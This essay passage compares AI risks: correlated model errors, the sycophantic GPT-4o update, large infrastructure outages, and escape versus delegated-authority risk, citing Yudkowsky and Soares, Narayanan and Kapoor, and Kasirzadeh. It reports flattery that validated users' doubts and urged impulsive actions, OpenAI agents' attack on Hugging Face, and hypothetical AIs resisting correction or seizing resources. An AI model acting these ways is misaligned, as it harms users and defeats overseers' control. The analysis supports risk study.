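Suppose each of 1,000 sites, such as hospitals or waterworks, has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. On average ten fail per year, whether the sites run separate systems or copies of the same one. If the systems fail independently, between 4 and 16 sites fail in most years, and effectively never all 1,000. If the systems are identical and fail only together, 99 years out of 100 have no failures, and in the remaining year all 1,000 sites fail.

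If every failed site did the same harm regardless of the others, the two arrangements would be equally bad on average. But failures usually get worse in company. A hospital that loses its computers can send patients to the next hospital, unless that one has lost its computers too, and repair crews can visit only so many places in a day. A simple way to represent this is to let harm equal the square of the number of sites that fail. For identical systems, the expected harm per year is then

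*0.01 × 1,000² = 10,000*

For independent systems, the expected square is the square of the average plus the variance:

*10² + 9.9 ≈ 110*

Sharing one system makes the expected harm about 90 times greater, although the expected number of failures has not changed.

Most real systems fall between these extremes. Engineers who assess nuclear power stations use a common-cause share, which they call the beta factor. It is the part of each unit's failures that comes from something that strikes every unit at once. With a share of 10%, each site has a 0.9% chance of failing on its own and a 0.1% chance of failing along with all the others, so the expected harm is

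*0.001 × 1,000² + 0.999 × (9² + 8.9) ≈ 1,090*

| Common-cause share | Expected failures per year | Chance that all 1,000 fail together in a year | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | practically zero | 110 |
| 1% | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 208 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,090 |
| 100% | 10 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |

Even a share of 1% nearly doubles the expected harm. At 10%, more than nine-tenths of the harm comes from an event that happens about once in a thousand years, so past experience is a poor guide. Over ten years, the independent sites would have about 100 failures, while the identical ones would have a 90% chance of having none, so a manager comparing their records would probably choose the identical systems.

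The factor of 90 depends on the assumption that harm grows with the square of the number of failures. If harm grew with the power of 1.5, the factor would be about ten. A large supplier may also be able to afford better testing than 1,000 small ones, so a shared system could fail less often. But with squared harm, it would have to fail about 90 times less often to do as little harm as the separate systems.

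To strike many places at once, a shared fault also needs a trigger that reaches every copy at the same time. Every Boeing 737 MAX carried MCAS, but it misfired only on planes where a sensor had failed. By contrast, a heatwave, a date or a software update can trigger a fault in every copy within hours.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Buying from several suppliers should lower the common-cause share if their products fail in different ways. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined whether language models fail differently from one another. They used two large sets of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 349 models and the other from 71. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

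In the larger set, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the smaller set, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Suppliers that compete to improve their models may therefore be making their remaining mistakes more alike.

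One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. A hospital that bought one to check the other would have had almost no check, and no easy way to find that out.

The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong on the same occasion, so it is not a common-cause share. Some of the agreement may also occur because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The reason for the agreement makes little difference to an operator who hopes a second model will catch the first one's errors.

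More recent work supports this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The study also let 15 models vote. If each model were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right more than 99% of the time. The actual vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Part of that gap may come from weaker models outvoting better ones. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a user would not have known which one to believe.

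*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. On some of these, all 37 gave the same wrong answer. A few may have a mistake in the answer key, but for the rest, adding another supplier would not have helped.

Shared errors also weaken supervision by AI, because a model that would give the same wrong answer itself will mark it as correct. Kim and colleagues had some models grade the answers of others and found that the graders gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves.

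#### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call wide reliance on a single algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", after fields planted with one crop. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that such reliance can make everyone worse off even if the algorithm never breaks down and is more accurate than the people it replaces.

Suppose two firms take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from three applicants, one of whom is outstanding. Each firm's staff rank her first 50% of the time, second 25% and third 25%. A program that both firms can buy ranks her first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. If both firms use the program, they get the same ranking, and one of them hires her 80% of the time. If both rely on their staff, one of them hires her about 81% of the time, because the second firm's staff judge the remaining applicants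 independently.

Each firm still has a reason to buy the program. If its rival relies on staff, buying the program raises the firm's chance of hiring her from 40.6% to 47.5%. If the rival uses the program, buying it too raises the chance from 37.5% to 40%. Both firms therefore buy it and end up slightly worse off than if neither had.

Kim and colleagues tested this theory in a simulated job market with real résumés. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed their top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' decisions had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates. Firms still hired best when they used the newest models, whose accuracy made up for their similar errors, and applicants on average got jobs they liked better when all firms used one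 model.

Monoculture in hiring is therefore not clearly harmful. The case against monoculture is stronger for a power grid or a hospital network, where slightly better average performance does little to make up for everything failing at once.

### One change and 500 million users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and agreed with them, and OpenAI said it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

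In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had weakened another signal that had limited flattery. People sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

OpenAI's routine tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update on 24 and 25 April. Users quickly noticed the flattery and posted examples. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. The next day the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

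A small trial can easily miss a rare harm. Suppose, using an invented rate, that one user in 100,000 is seriously harmed by following a flattering answer. A trial with 50,000 users would have about a 60% chance of including no such person, while 500 million users would include about 5,000. OpenAI published no estimate of how many people the update harmed, and the number may have been small. The fault was also harder to see than a power cut, because each conversation seemed satisfactory to the person having it.

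OpenAI ran every copy and had kept the old version, so it could reverse the change within days. Both the update and the correction reached a very large number of people at once.

### How a cascade develops

An outage at Microsoft on 12 November 2026 was both a common-cause failure and a cascade, because many servers shared a defect and those that failed passed their work to the rest.

The outage began in a networking gateway, a large group of servers that direct traffic to email and other Microsoft 365 services. According to Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive quoted in Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage*, a fix that the company had been rolling out since July contained a defect that could make the servers stop responding under heavy load. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months without causing trouble. Microsoft's load tests had concentrated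 on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, but the defect was worse on newer machines with more cores.

On 12 November nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service because of an unrelated problem the day before. The remaining servers therefore each had to carry

*1 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.16*

times their usual load, or about 16% more. Microsoft Teams, the company's chat and meeting service, had also moved its traffic onto this gateway from another one about 15 hours before the outage. Then American demand reached its daily peak, and servers began to fail.

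Lamanna said that the missing capacity had no effect on its own. An example with invented numbers shows how that can be true. Suppose a gateway normally runs at 70% of its limit, so it can lose up to 30% of its servers. Extra traffic raises the load to 84%, leaving a 16% margin, still enough to cover the missing 14% of servers. A hidden defect then lowers the true limit by 5%. The margin shrinks to just under 12%, and the gateway fails, though it would have survived any two of the three problems.

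After that, the load on each surviving server grows faster and faster. When half the servers have failed, each remaining server carries twice its normal load, and when 80% have failed, it carries five times. In less than two hours, more than 80% of Microsoft's servers had stopped responding. Lamanna applied that figure to the whole gateway, but El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), which summarises the later incident report, applies it to North America.

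Microsoft had prepared for server failures, but some of its preparations helped this one spread. Its systems automatically move users off a failed server, which usually keeps the service running but this time overloaded the next server. Microsoft also runs two gateway systems, which it describes as independent and different in kind, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Moving Teams from one to the other was a normal use of that arrangement, but it added load to the gateway with the defect. Barriers between regions should have contained the damage but did not. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that Lamanna blamed "a separate issue" for this without describing it.

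Cascades are also difficult to undo. A server that came back while most others were still down received all the waiting traffic and failed again, so engineers had to bring servers back in large blocks, in some cases more than half a region at a time. They could not fix the defect by cancelling the latest update, because it was months old. They wrote a new update that restored the earlier code, and had to restart each server before and after installing it.

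Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, was down for 23 hours and 50 minutes. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the outage affected hundreds of British hospitals, surgeries and community health services. Some cancelled operations, and some staff worked from paper records. The consultancy Anderson Economic Group put the losses at about $7 billion, though such early estimates are rough.

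Microsoft had already experienced a similar failure in October 2025. ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained* describes how a software bug caused a safeguard to miss a faulty configuration change, and how servers then dropped out, leaving the load unevenly spread across the rest. That outage lasted about eight hours. The resemblance suggests that a cascade does not require exceptionally bad luck.

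### CrowdStrike and the grounded flights

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike caused the most widespread recent common-cause failure by sending a new configuration file to Windows computers that ran its software. The file required the software to check a twenty-first input value, but the software supplied only twenty. When the software tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed. The failure did not spread from one computer to another. The mismatch had gone unnoticed for months because earlier files had never used the twenty-first value.

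CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, according to Microsoft, it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines, hospitals and banks relied on many of them. Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to restart many of them by hand, so recovery took days. A low market share does not limit the harm much if the customers are organisations that everybody else depends on.

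The US ground stop of 13 November 2026 started at a single radio communications site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where a technician was installing a router. The technician worked for L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports the preliminary explanation that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress on 1 December. According to Bedford, the main fibre-optic line had a fault that the technician did not know about, and the router could not configure itself properly. The technician forced the installation through, which set off a flood of messages over a backup line.

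The FAA's older equipment became unstable when it received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. This disturbed radio and radar signals at 17 of the 22 centres that handle high-altitude traffic, according to the agency's figures in MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. The FAA halted departures until 8:15 that evening, nearly five hours after the trouble began. Some radio and radar kept working, and the roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely.

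The FAA reports about 12,462 cancelled flights that day, 9,082 of them by major airlines. The tracking company FlightAware counted 9,132, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. The FAA warns that the ground stop did not cause all of the cancellations, so its total is best read as an upper limit on the number caused by the stop.

Most of this disruption came from a precaution. The network had become unreliable, and the FAA chose to stop flights rather than let controllers work with intermittent signals. In the Microsoft and CrowdStrike failures, the service stopped without anyone choosing to stop it.

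### Suspicions of AI

None of these explanations involves an AI system. Microsoft said its outage had nothing to do with AI or a cyberattack. According to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026), Bedford said on 14 November that investigators had "zero evidence" of anything related to AI. The failures are relevant to AI risks because they show how shared systems fail, and a shared AI model could fail in the same ways.

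Many people still suspected AI, with some reason, because the FAA had begun introducing an AI tool called SMART the day before the ground stop. While flights were still grounded, an unnamed FAA employee told a journalist that the problem seemed to have "AI type implications", according to Hindustan Times' *FAA employee explains possible cause of nationwide ground stop on flights*. When asked about AI, Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said that nothing could be ruled out yet. He also reminded reporters to call it "SI", presumably for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, according to Jalopnik's *FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop Definitely Not Because Of New AI Air Traffic*. The name of SMART's maker, Air Space Intelligence, probably added to the suspicion, since its initials are also the usual abbreviation for artificial superintelligence. The company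 quickly denied any connection.

The timing also raised suspicion. Gulf News' *Microsoft, FAA, and Chase outages highlight vulnerabilities in critical systems* lists six disruptions between 12 and 17 November, including those at the bank JPMorgan Chase, at United Airlines and on an internal National Security Agency network. It found no evidence of a common cause, though the cause of the agency's disruption was still unknown. After two very large outages, journalists and the public were also looking for more. United's outage lasted just over 90 minutes and might have attracted much less notice in an ordinary week.

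From outside, an outage looks much the same whether a router, a criminal or an AI caused it. The affected organisations hold the logs that could identify the cause, and they have reputations and contracts to protect. Three weeks after the ground stop, the parties still disagreed about the role of an ordinary router. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, said the router was sound and L3Harris had set it up wrongly. According to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*, he also said L3Harris had not handed over its network logs, while the company said officials had been reading them since 14 November.

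This uncertainty could lead to mistakes in both directions. People who blame every failure on a superintelligence will overlook defective routers. But if an AI did cause an outage, officials might also say at first, honestly, that there was no sign of it. OpenAI needed more than a week to discover that its own agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

### Shared models in finance

Financial firms can harm one another without sharing a network, because they trade in the same markets. If many of them sell the same asset at once, its price falls, which can give others a reason to sell.

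Suppose 20 funds hold the same asset, and each fund's sale lowers the price by one percentage point. If they all use a model that triggers a sale after a 5% fall, bad news that takes 5% off the price makes all 20 sell, and the total fall is 25%. If their limits are instead 5%, 7%, 9% and so on, the same news makes only the first fund sell, which brings the fall to 6%. The next fund would sell only at 7%, so the selling stops.

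The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 showed how fast such feedback can be. US regulators reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). In an already nervous market, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts, then passed them rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

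The program had no way to tell this trading from real demand. If each contract it sold changed hands *m* times within a minute, the next minute's sales would include

*0.09 × m*

contracts for every one it had just sold. Once *m* passed about 11, its own sales would be enough to make it sell faster. The Dow Jones index of leading shares fell about 9% below its opening level, most of it within minutes. An automatic five-second pause at the futures exchange then gave buyers time to return, and prices had largely recovered by three o'clock. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

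None of these programs was broadly intelligent, and they did not share a design. They only reacted to the same market at great speed. The explanation of the crash has also changed since. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a trader working from his parents' house near London with contributing to it by placing large orders he meant to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty to market manipulation offences. The charges came five years after the crash, even though the market records every trade.

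Regulators worry that AI could make firms behave more alike. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together the financial authorities of the largest economies, named dependence on a few suppliers and closer correlation between markets among its main concerns in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that firms relying on the same models or data could take similar positions and react the same way under stress. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank and another regulator, the three largest suppliers accounted for 44% of the outside model providers that firms named. Only 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions, though that share may well have risen since.

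Experiments do not clearly show that AI traders will follow the herd. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), the US Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated classic trading experiments with language models. The models relied more on their own information than human participants had and copied other traders less often, although they could be led to follow the herd when told to maximise profit. This is reassuring about imitation, but models with the same training may reach the same conclusion without copying anyone. That is closer to what Kim and colleagues measured, and in the market it would look just as much like herding.

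### What has kept these failures temporary

Nearly everything that stopped in these cases was running again within days. The systems did nothing to prevent repair, and their owners could return to an earlier version, as OpenAI and Microsoft did. The equipment was also usually undamaged, which matters because a grounded aircraft can fly the next morning, while a burnt-out transformer may take many months to replace.

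People also had fallbacks. Hospital staff wrote on paper, controllers used the radio frequencies that still worked, and exchanges could cancel trades afterwards. These fallbacks work only for a limited time. Microsoft's email system normally keeps trying to deliver a message for 24 hours, and its mailboxes were down for 23 hours and 50 minutes. The company extended the period to 48 hours during the outage, and no email was lost, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). No similar extension was possible for patients waiting for an operation or an urgent cancer referral.

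Engineers need working tools to repair a fault. The Microsoft outage also affected Anthropic and OpenAI, which rely on Microsoft's services. If engineers come to need an AI model to find faults in complex software, and the model runs on the system that has failed, they will have to make the repair without it. Power companies face the same problem after a total blackout, because most power stations need electricity to start. They deal with it by keeping a few stations that can start without outside power and by practising the restart.

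## Which risk is greater

The main reason to think escape risk is greater is that a capable, misaligned AI might work against the people who tried to correct it. Engineers faced no such opposition from MCAS. Once they understood what was wrong with it, they rewrote it and the 737 MAX went back into service. On the other hand, limited systems have already killed hundreds of people, while there is no confirmed case of an AI keeping power for long against operators trying to remove it.

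| Count | Escape risk | Delegated-authority risk |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Unknown for a catastrophe, though contained incidents have occurred | High for local harm, unknown for a catastrophe |
| Worst case | Extinction or permanent loss of control | Nuclear war, or the lasting collapse of several vital services |
| Warning time | Early systems give themselves away, but later ones may hide | Often years of complaints and near misses, then seconds |
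| Resistance to correction | The system itself may resist | People may not be able to afford to switch the system off |
| Recovery | Possible while people still have enough power to act | Usually possible if fallbacks and equipment survive |

Local harm from delegated authority requires only a flaw and enough authority, and both are common. A global catastrophe also requires that the flawed system reach a great many places, or something like a nuclear arsenal, and that the fallbacks fail. Nobody has measured how often these conditions would occur together, or how often the conditions for an escape would.

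The two risks differ more clearly in their worst cases. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction from irreversible collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which people may survive and even prosper but can never regain influence over their future. Human populations are widely scattered, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why no group would survive and adapt. A limited AI that failed while running a power grid would do nothing further to the survivors. An AI that planned ahead and needed the same land or energy as the survivors might keep taking it until nobody was left. Both risks could lead to permanent disempowerment.

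Dependence can make a limited system almost as hard to remove as one that resists. Suppose a hospital network's AI makes errors that kill 50 patients a year, and replacing it would cause a year of disruption that kills 400. After eight years, the errors will have killed as many people as the replacement would have. But a manager who looks only one year ahead will keep the faulty system every year. The hospitals can, however, prepare for a safer replacement, for example by keeping trained staff. A system that resisted could respond to each attempt to remove it, so a method that worked once might fail the next time.

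### No second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the best-known case that superintelligence outweighs every other danger from AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that training can make an AI very good at pursuing goals without letting its developers choose those goals. They argue that a superintelligence with its own goals would take the resources people need to live, even if it didn't hate anyone.

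The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, explains why Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect ordinary engineering to solve this. "Before" is the period when an AI cannot kill everyone or resist correction, and "After" begins once it can. Researchers can test their methods only Before, but the methods must work After. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to testing whether a colleague would make a safe national dictator by making him mock dictator of a town. He may behave well there because the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job.

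Researchers could test an AI by trying to trick it into thinking it had a chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than one that would recognise a real chance, so the test still examines the wrong system. They make the same objection to having several superintelligences police one another, since people would get only one try at that too.

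Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) draws a lesson from spacecraft. NASA built the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio so engineers could correct mistakes after launch. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the lander's battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and the lander could no longer receive corrections. Similarly, an AI's off switch gives little protection against an error that also disables the switch.

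If this is right, society can reduce the risk of giving a limited AI wide authority by learning from each accident, as it did after the 737 MAX crashes, though each accident would do terrible harm. A single failure with a superintelligence would leave no chance to learn, so it could do more harm than all the recoverable failures combined.

In the comments on *Irretrievability*, one commenter quotes three earlier replies to Yudkowsky. Christiano expected researchers to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks suggested that AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it. Joe Carlsmith pointed out that people can learn from failures that fall short of catastrophe. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he never denied any of this, and that what matters is whether people will learn enough. Both sides can therefore accept that there is a first critical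 attempt. Their main disagreement is about how much knowledge from weaker systems will carry over to it.

Having only one attempt does not make failure likely. As another commenter points out, each side in a war gets one try, and one of them often wins. Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that an AI would gain the ability to defeat humanity, and that methods tested Before would work badly After. Some failures of limited systems would also be final, which weakens their argument as a comparison of the two risks. If a false alarm led to a full-scale nuclear war, regulators could not withdraw the warning system and try again.

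A third commenter restates the problem as whether drift outpaces correction, much like the comparison of gains and withdrawals in the small model of authority. When Viking lost its antenna, the rate of correction fell to zero. This framing applies to both risks, since dependence on a limited system can also slow correction.

### Power that people grant

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect people to keep control even of very capable AI. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), their best-known essay, distinguishes capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. They accept that capability is likely to keep growing, but they argue that it leads to a loss of control only if it brings power, and that uncontrolled power does harm only if it works against people. Narayanan and Kapoor want to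 prevent greater capability from bringing power, while those who fear superintelligence mostly rely on alignment to prevent that power from being used against people.

Narayanan and Kapoor list many ways to control an AI system. An organisation can give the system only the access its task requires, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. Auditors can examine it before and during use. A simpler and more reliable AI can oversee a more capable one. None of these methods requires a person to approve every action, because Narayanan and Kapoor think that person would usually end up approving actions without scrutinising them.

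Narayanan and Kapoor's case also rests on how slowly organisations adopt technology. Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), that he expects AI's effects to unfold over decades, because many steps lie between a new capability and its use across an economy. Each step gives people a chance to intervene. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. They think it is not particularly hard to control AI without solving alignment.

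Self-driving cars are their main example of competition rewarding safety. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, became the leader in safety. Cruise, which was more aggressive, lost its licence and headed for closure, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. This is encouraging, but a car crash is visible and it is usually clear who is responsible, whereas a company that gives an AI slightly too much access may see only the savings for years.

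Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge exceptions: competition could be unusually fierce, or one company's AI could control so many devices that its failure would be a disaster for everyone. They treat an agent that escapes and copies itself as a problem of misalignment. They leave military AI out of their analysis, which excludes AI authority over nuclear weapons, perhaps the most dangerous kind to delegate.

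In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in *AI as Normal Technology* that someone who wants to misuse AI need not wait for organisations to adopt it. They expect the outcome to depend on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. An AI that spread without permission would not have to wait for adoption either, so slow adoption protects much less against that risk than against the risk of giving a limited AI wide authority.

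AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the writer Scott Alexander and colleagues, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. It denies that control without alignment is enough and that society should give less priority to risks it considers speculative. The two sides also disagree about how far AI can surpass people. Alexander sees no reason why evolution would have made human forecasting nearly as good as forecasting can be. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI should be compared with trained people using good tools, whose ability improves as the tools do.

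### How small disruptions could add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause a permanent catastrophe. In the decisive hypothesis, abrupt, large-scale events cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society until a further event causes an irreversible collapse.

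In the decisive case, a single superintelligence starts the damage and can reach nearly every part of society. In the accumulative case, many AI systems cause local damage in different ways, and the effects combine. For example, a bank failure might reduce trust in government, which would make it harder to respond to a cyberattack.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with an invented future called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth. Convincing forgeries have made public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash and riots break out, while years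 of disinformation hamper the response. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks also begin to fail. Governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The scenario shows how harms that specialists usually study separately might make one another worse. But a simultaneous attack on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier damage contributed. A better test would use a shock that the world could survive in 2025 but not in 2040. The scenario also involves misuse as well as faulty systems, since criminals and governments do much of the earlier harm and somebody, never identified, must have launched the attack.

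Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. This supports her claim that a crisis can spread quickly, but it doesn't show that recovery would be impossible. The same connections also let countries send one another vaccines, money and engineers.

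A second objection is that nobody could track so many interactions. Kasirzadeh answers that facing the complexity is better than ignoring it, and proposes simulations and a search for early warning signs. She leaves the thresholds to later work, so a government cannot yet use the hypothesis to judge how close it is to collapse.

The most important open question about Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is probably whether a society's capacity for self-correction shrinks as damage builds up, as she expects. In an invented example, a society starts with 100 units of resilience, loses 6 a year to disruptions and repairs 4. After 25 years it has 50, and from then on it is in danger from a shock that destroys any society with less than 50. But people may repair more when more is broken. If they repair a fifth of the missing resilience each year, resilience settles at 70 and the society survives the shock.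 If they repair only a tenth, it settles at 40 and the shock destroys the society.

How fast a catastrophe develops is separate from how capable the AI is. Either a highly capable AI or a limited one could cause a sudden or a gradual catastrophe, so the decisive and accumulative hypotheses are not equivalent to escape risk and delegated-authority risk, respectively.

| | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
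| **Highly capable AI** | A superintelligence seizes the resources people depend on | An AI that seeks influence gains authority for years by being useful |
| **Limited system** | A false alarm from a warning system starts a nuclear war | Faulty systems in many institutions wear away skills and trust |

Kasirzadeh notes that her argument applies to general superintelligence and also to narrower AI with extreme, uncontrollable abilities in one field, such as designing viruses. Such a system is quite different from a mediocre forecasting model that can disconnect a city. Expecting a gradual catastrophe is therefore not in itself a reason to worry more about limited systems. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, for example, depends on AI becoming very capable.

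### The expected-loss argument

Some people favour work on escape risk even though they think limited systems will fail far more often. Their reasoning multiplies the probability of each event by the number of people it would kill. Suppose a fault in a shared medical system has a 10% chance each year of killing 10,000 people. The expected loss is

*0.10 × 10,000 = 1,000 lives a year*

Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. It has the same expected loss if its yearly probability is

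*1,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 8 million*

Above this threshold probability, extinction has the greater expected loss. This calculation counts only people alive today. The threshold would be much lower if it also counted the future generations that would never exist.

The obvious objection is that nobody can estimate such a small probability. If an event has never happened, showing with 95% confidence that its yearly probability is below 1 in 8 million would take about 24 million years of observation. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that there are no comparable past events to count, no established theory from which to calculate, and no track record of forecasting events this rare. Readers may therefore mistake a forecaster's opinion for a measurement when it is given as a number.

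A related worry is that an argument of this form can justify almost anything. If a large enough disaster outweighs every ordinary harm even at a probability of one in a billion, anyone with a frightening enough story can claim society's resources. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging".

One reply is that most people who worry about escape risk do not think it is tiny. Yudkowsky and Soares think that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Their argument depends on whether they are right about the technology, not on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm.

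Another reply is that a government relies on some estimate of the extinction risk even if it never writes one down. If it spends everything on faulty controllers, it acts as though extinction were less likely than the threshold. The calculation shows that the government would have to believe the odds against extinction were at least 8 million to one, which few people could defend for a technology that is changing this quickly.

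Engineers sometimes estimate the probability of a rare accident by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. Suppose escape leads to extinction only after five steps, each with a 10% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The overall chance is 1 in 100,000, well above the threshold. If each step has a 3% chance instead, the overall chance is about 1 in 41 million, well below the threshold. Few experts could confidently distinguish 10% from 3% at any single step, yet that difference reverses the result. The method is still useful for finding which step matters most, but it can't settle which risk is greater.

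The expected-loss argument also supports concern about delegated authority more often than its supporters mention. It gives a reason to worry about the largest disasters, and limited systems can contribute to some of those. For example, a nuclear war that killed 100 million people would match the medical fault in expected deaths per year if its yearly probability were 1 in 100,000.

### What the surveys measure

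For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. The respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each of five scenarios was to be the cause. Two scenarios came from Christiano's *What failure looks like*, one about the pursuit of measurable goals and the other about systems that seek influence. The other three were a single superintelligence taking over, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse.

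The respondents disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely, and most were very uncertain of their own estimates. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because it predates ChatGPT and the spread of AI agents. Its respondents had also chosen to work on these dangers, so it shows how specialists divided the risk among the scenarios but not whether outsiders would have thought it serious.

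The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants, 89 of them "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reports the results by severity of outcome. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 2.13% chance that it would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before then. The AI experts' medians were 3% and 12%.

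Even the superforecasters' lower figure is far above the threshold. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, it is about 1 in 20,000 a year. But disasters that some people survive also account for much of the expected loss of life. Subtracting the two medians, a rough method, gives a 1.75% chance of such a disaster. Since it would kill at least 800 million people, the expected deaths are 14 million or more, compared with about 30 million for extinction. If such a disaster typically killed 2 billion people, the expected deaths from each would be about equal.

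*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Those asked about AI causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment gave a median of 5%. Others, asked only about cases where people could not control advanced AI, gave a median of 10%. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording seems to have affected the answers as much as the respondents' beliefs did. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part.

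All of these surveys separated some kinds of AI catastrophe from others, but none had a category for a limited system that fails while in charge of something vital. Their results therefore cannot settle how the risk of escape compares with the risk of delegated authority.

### How much an effort would achieve

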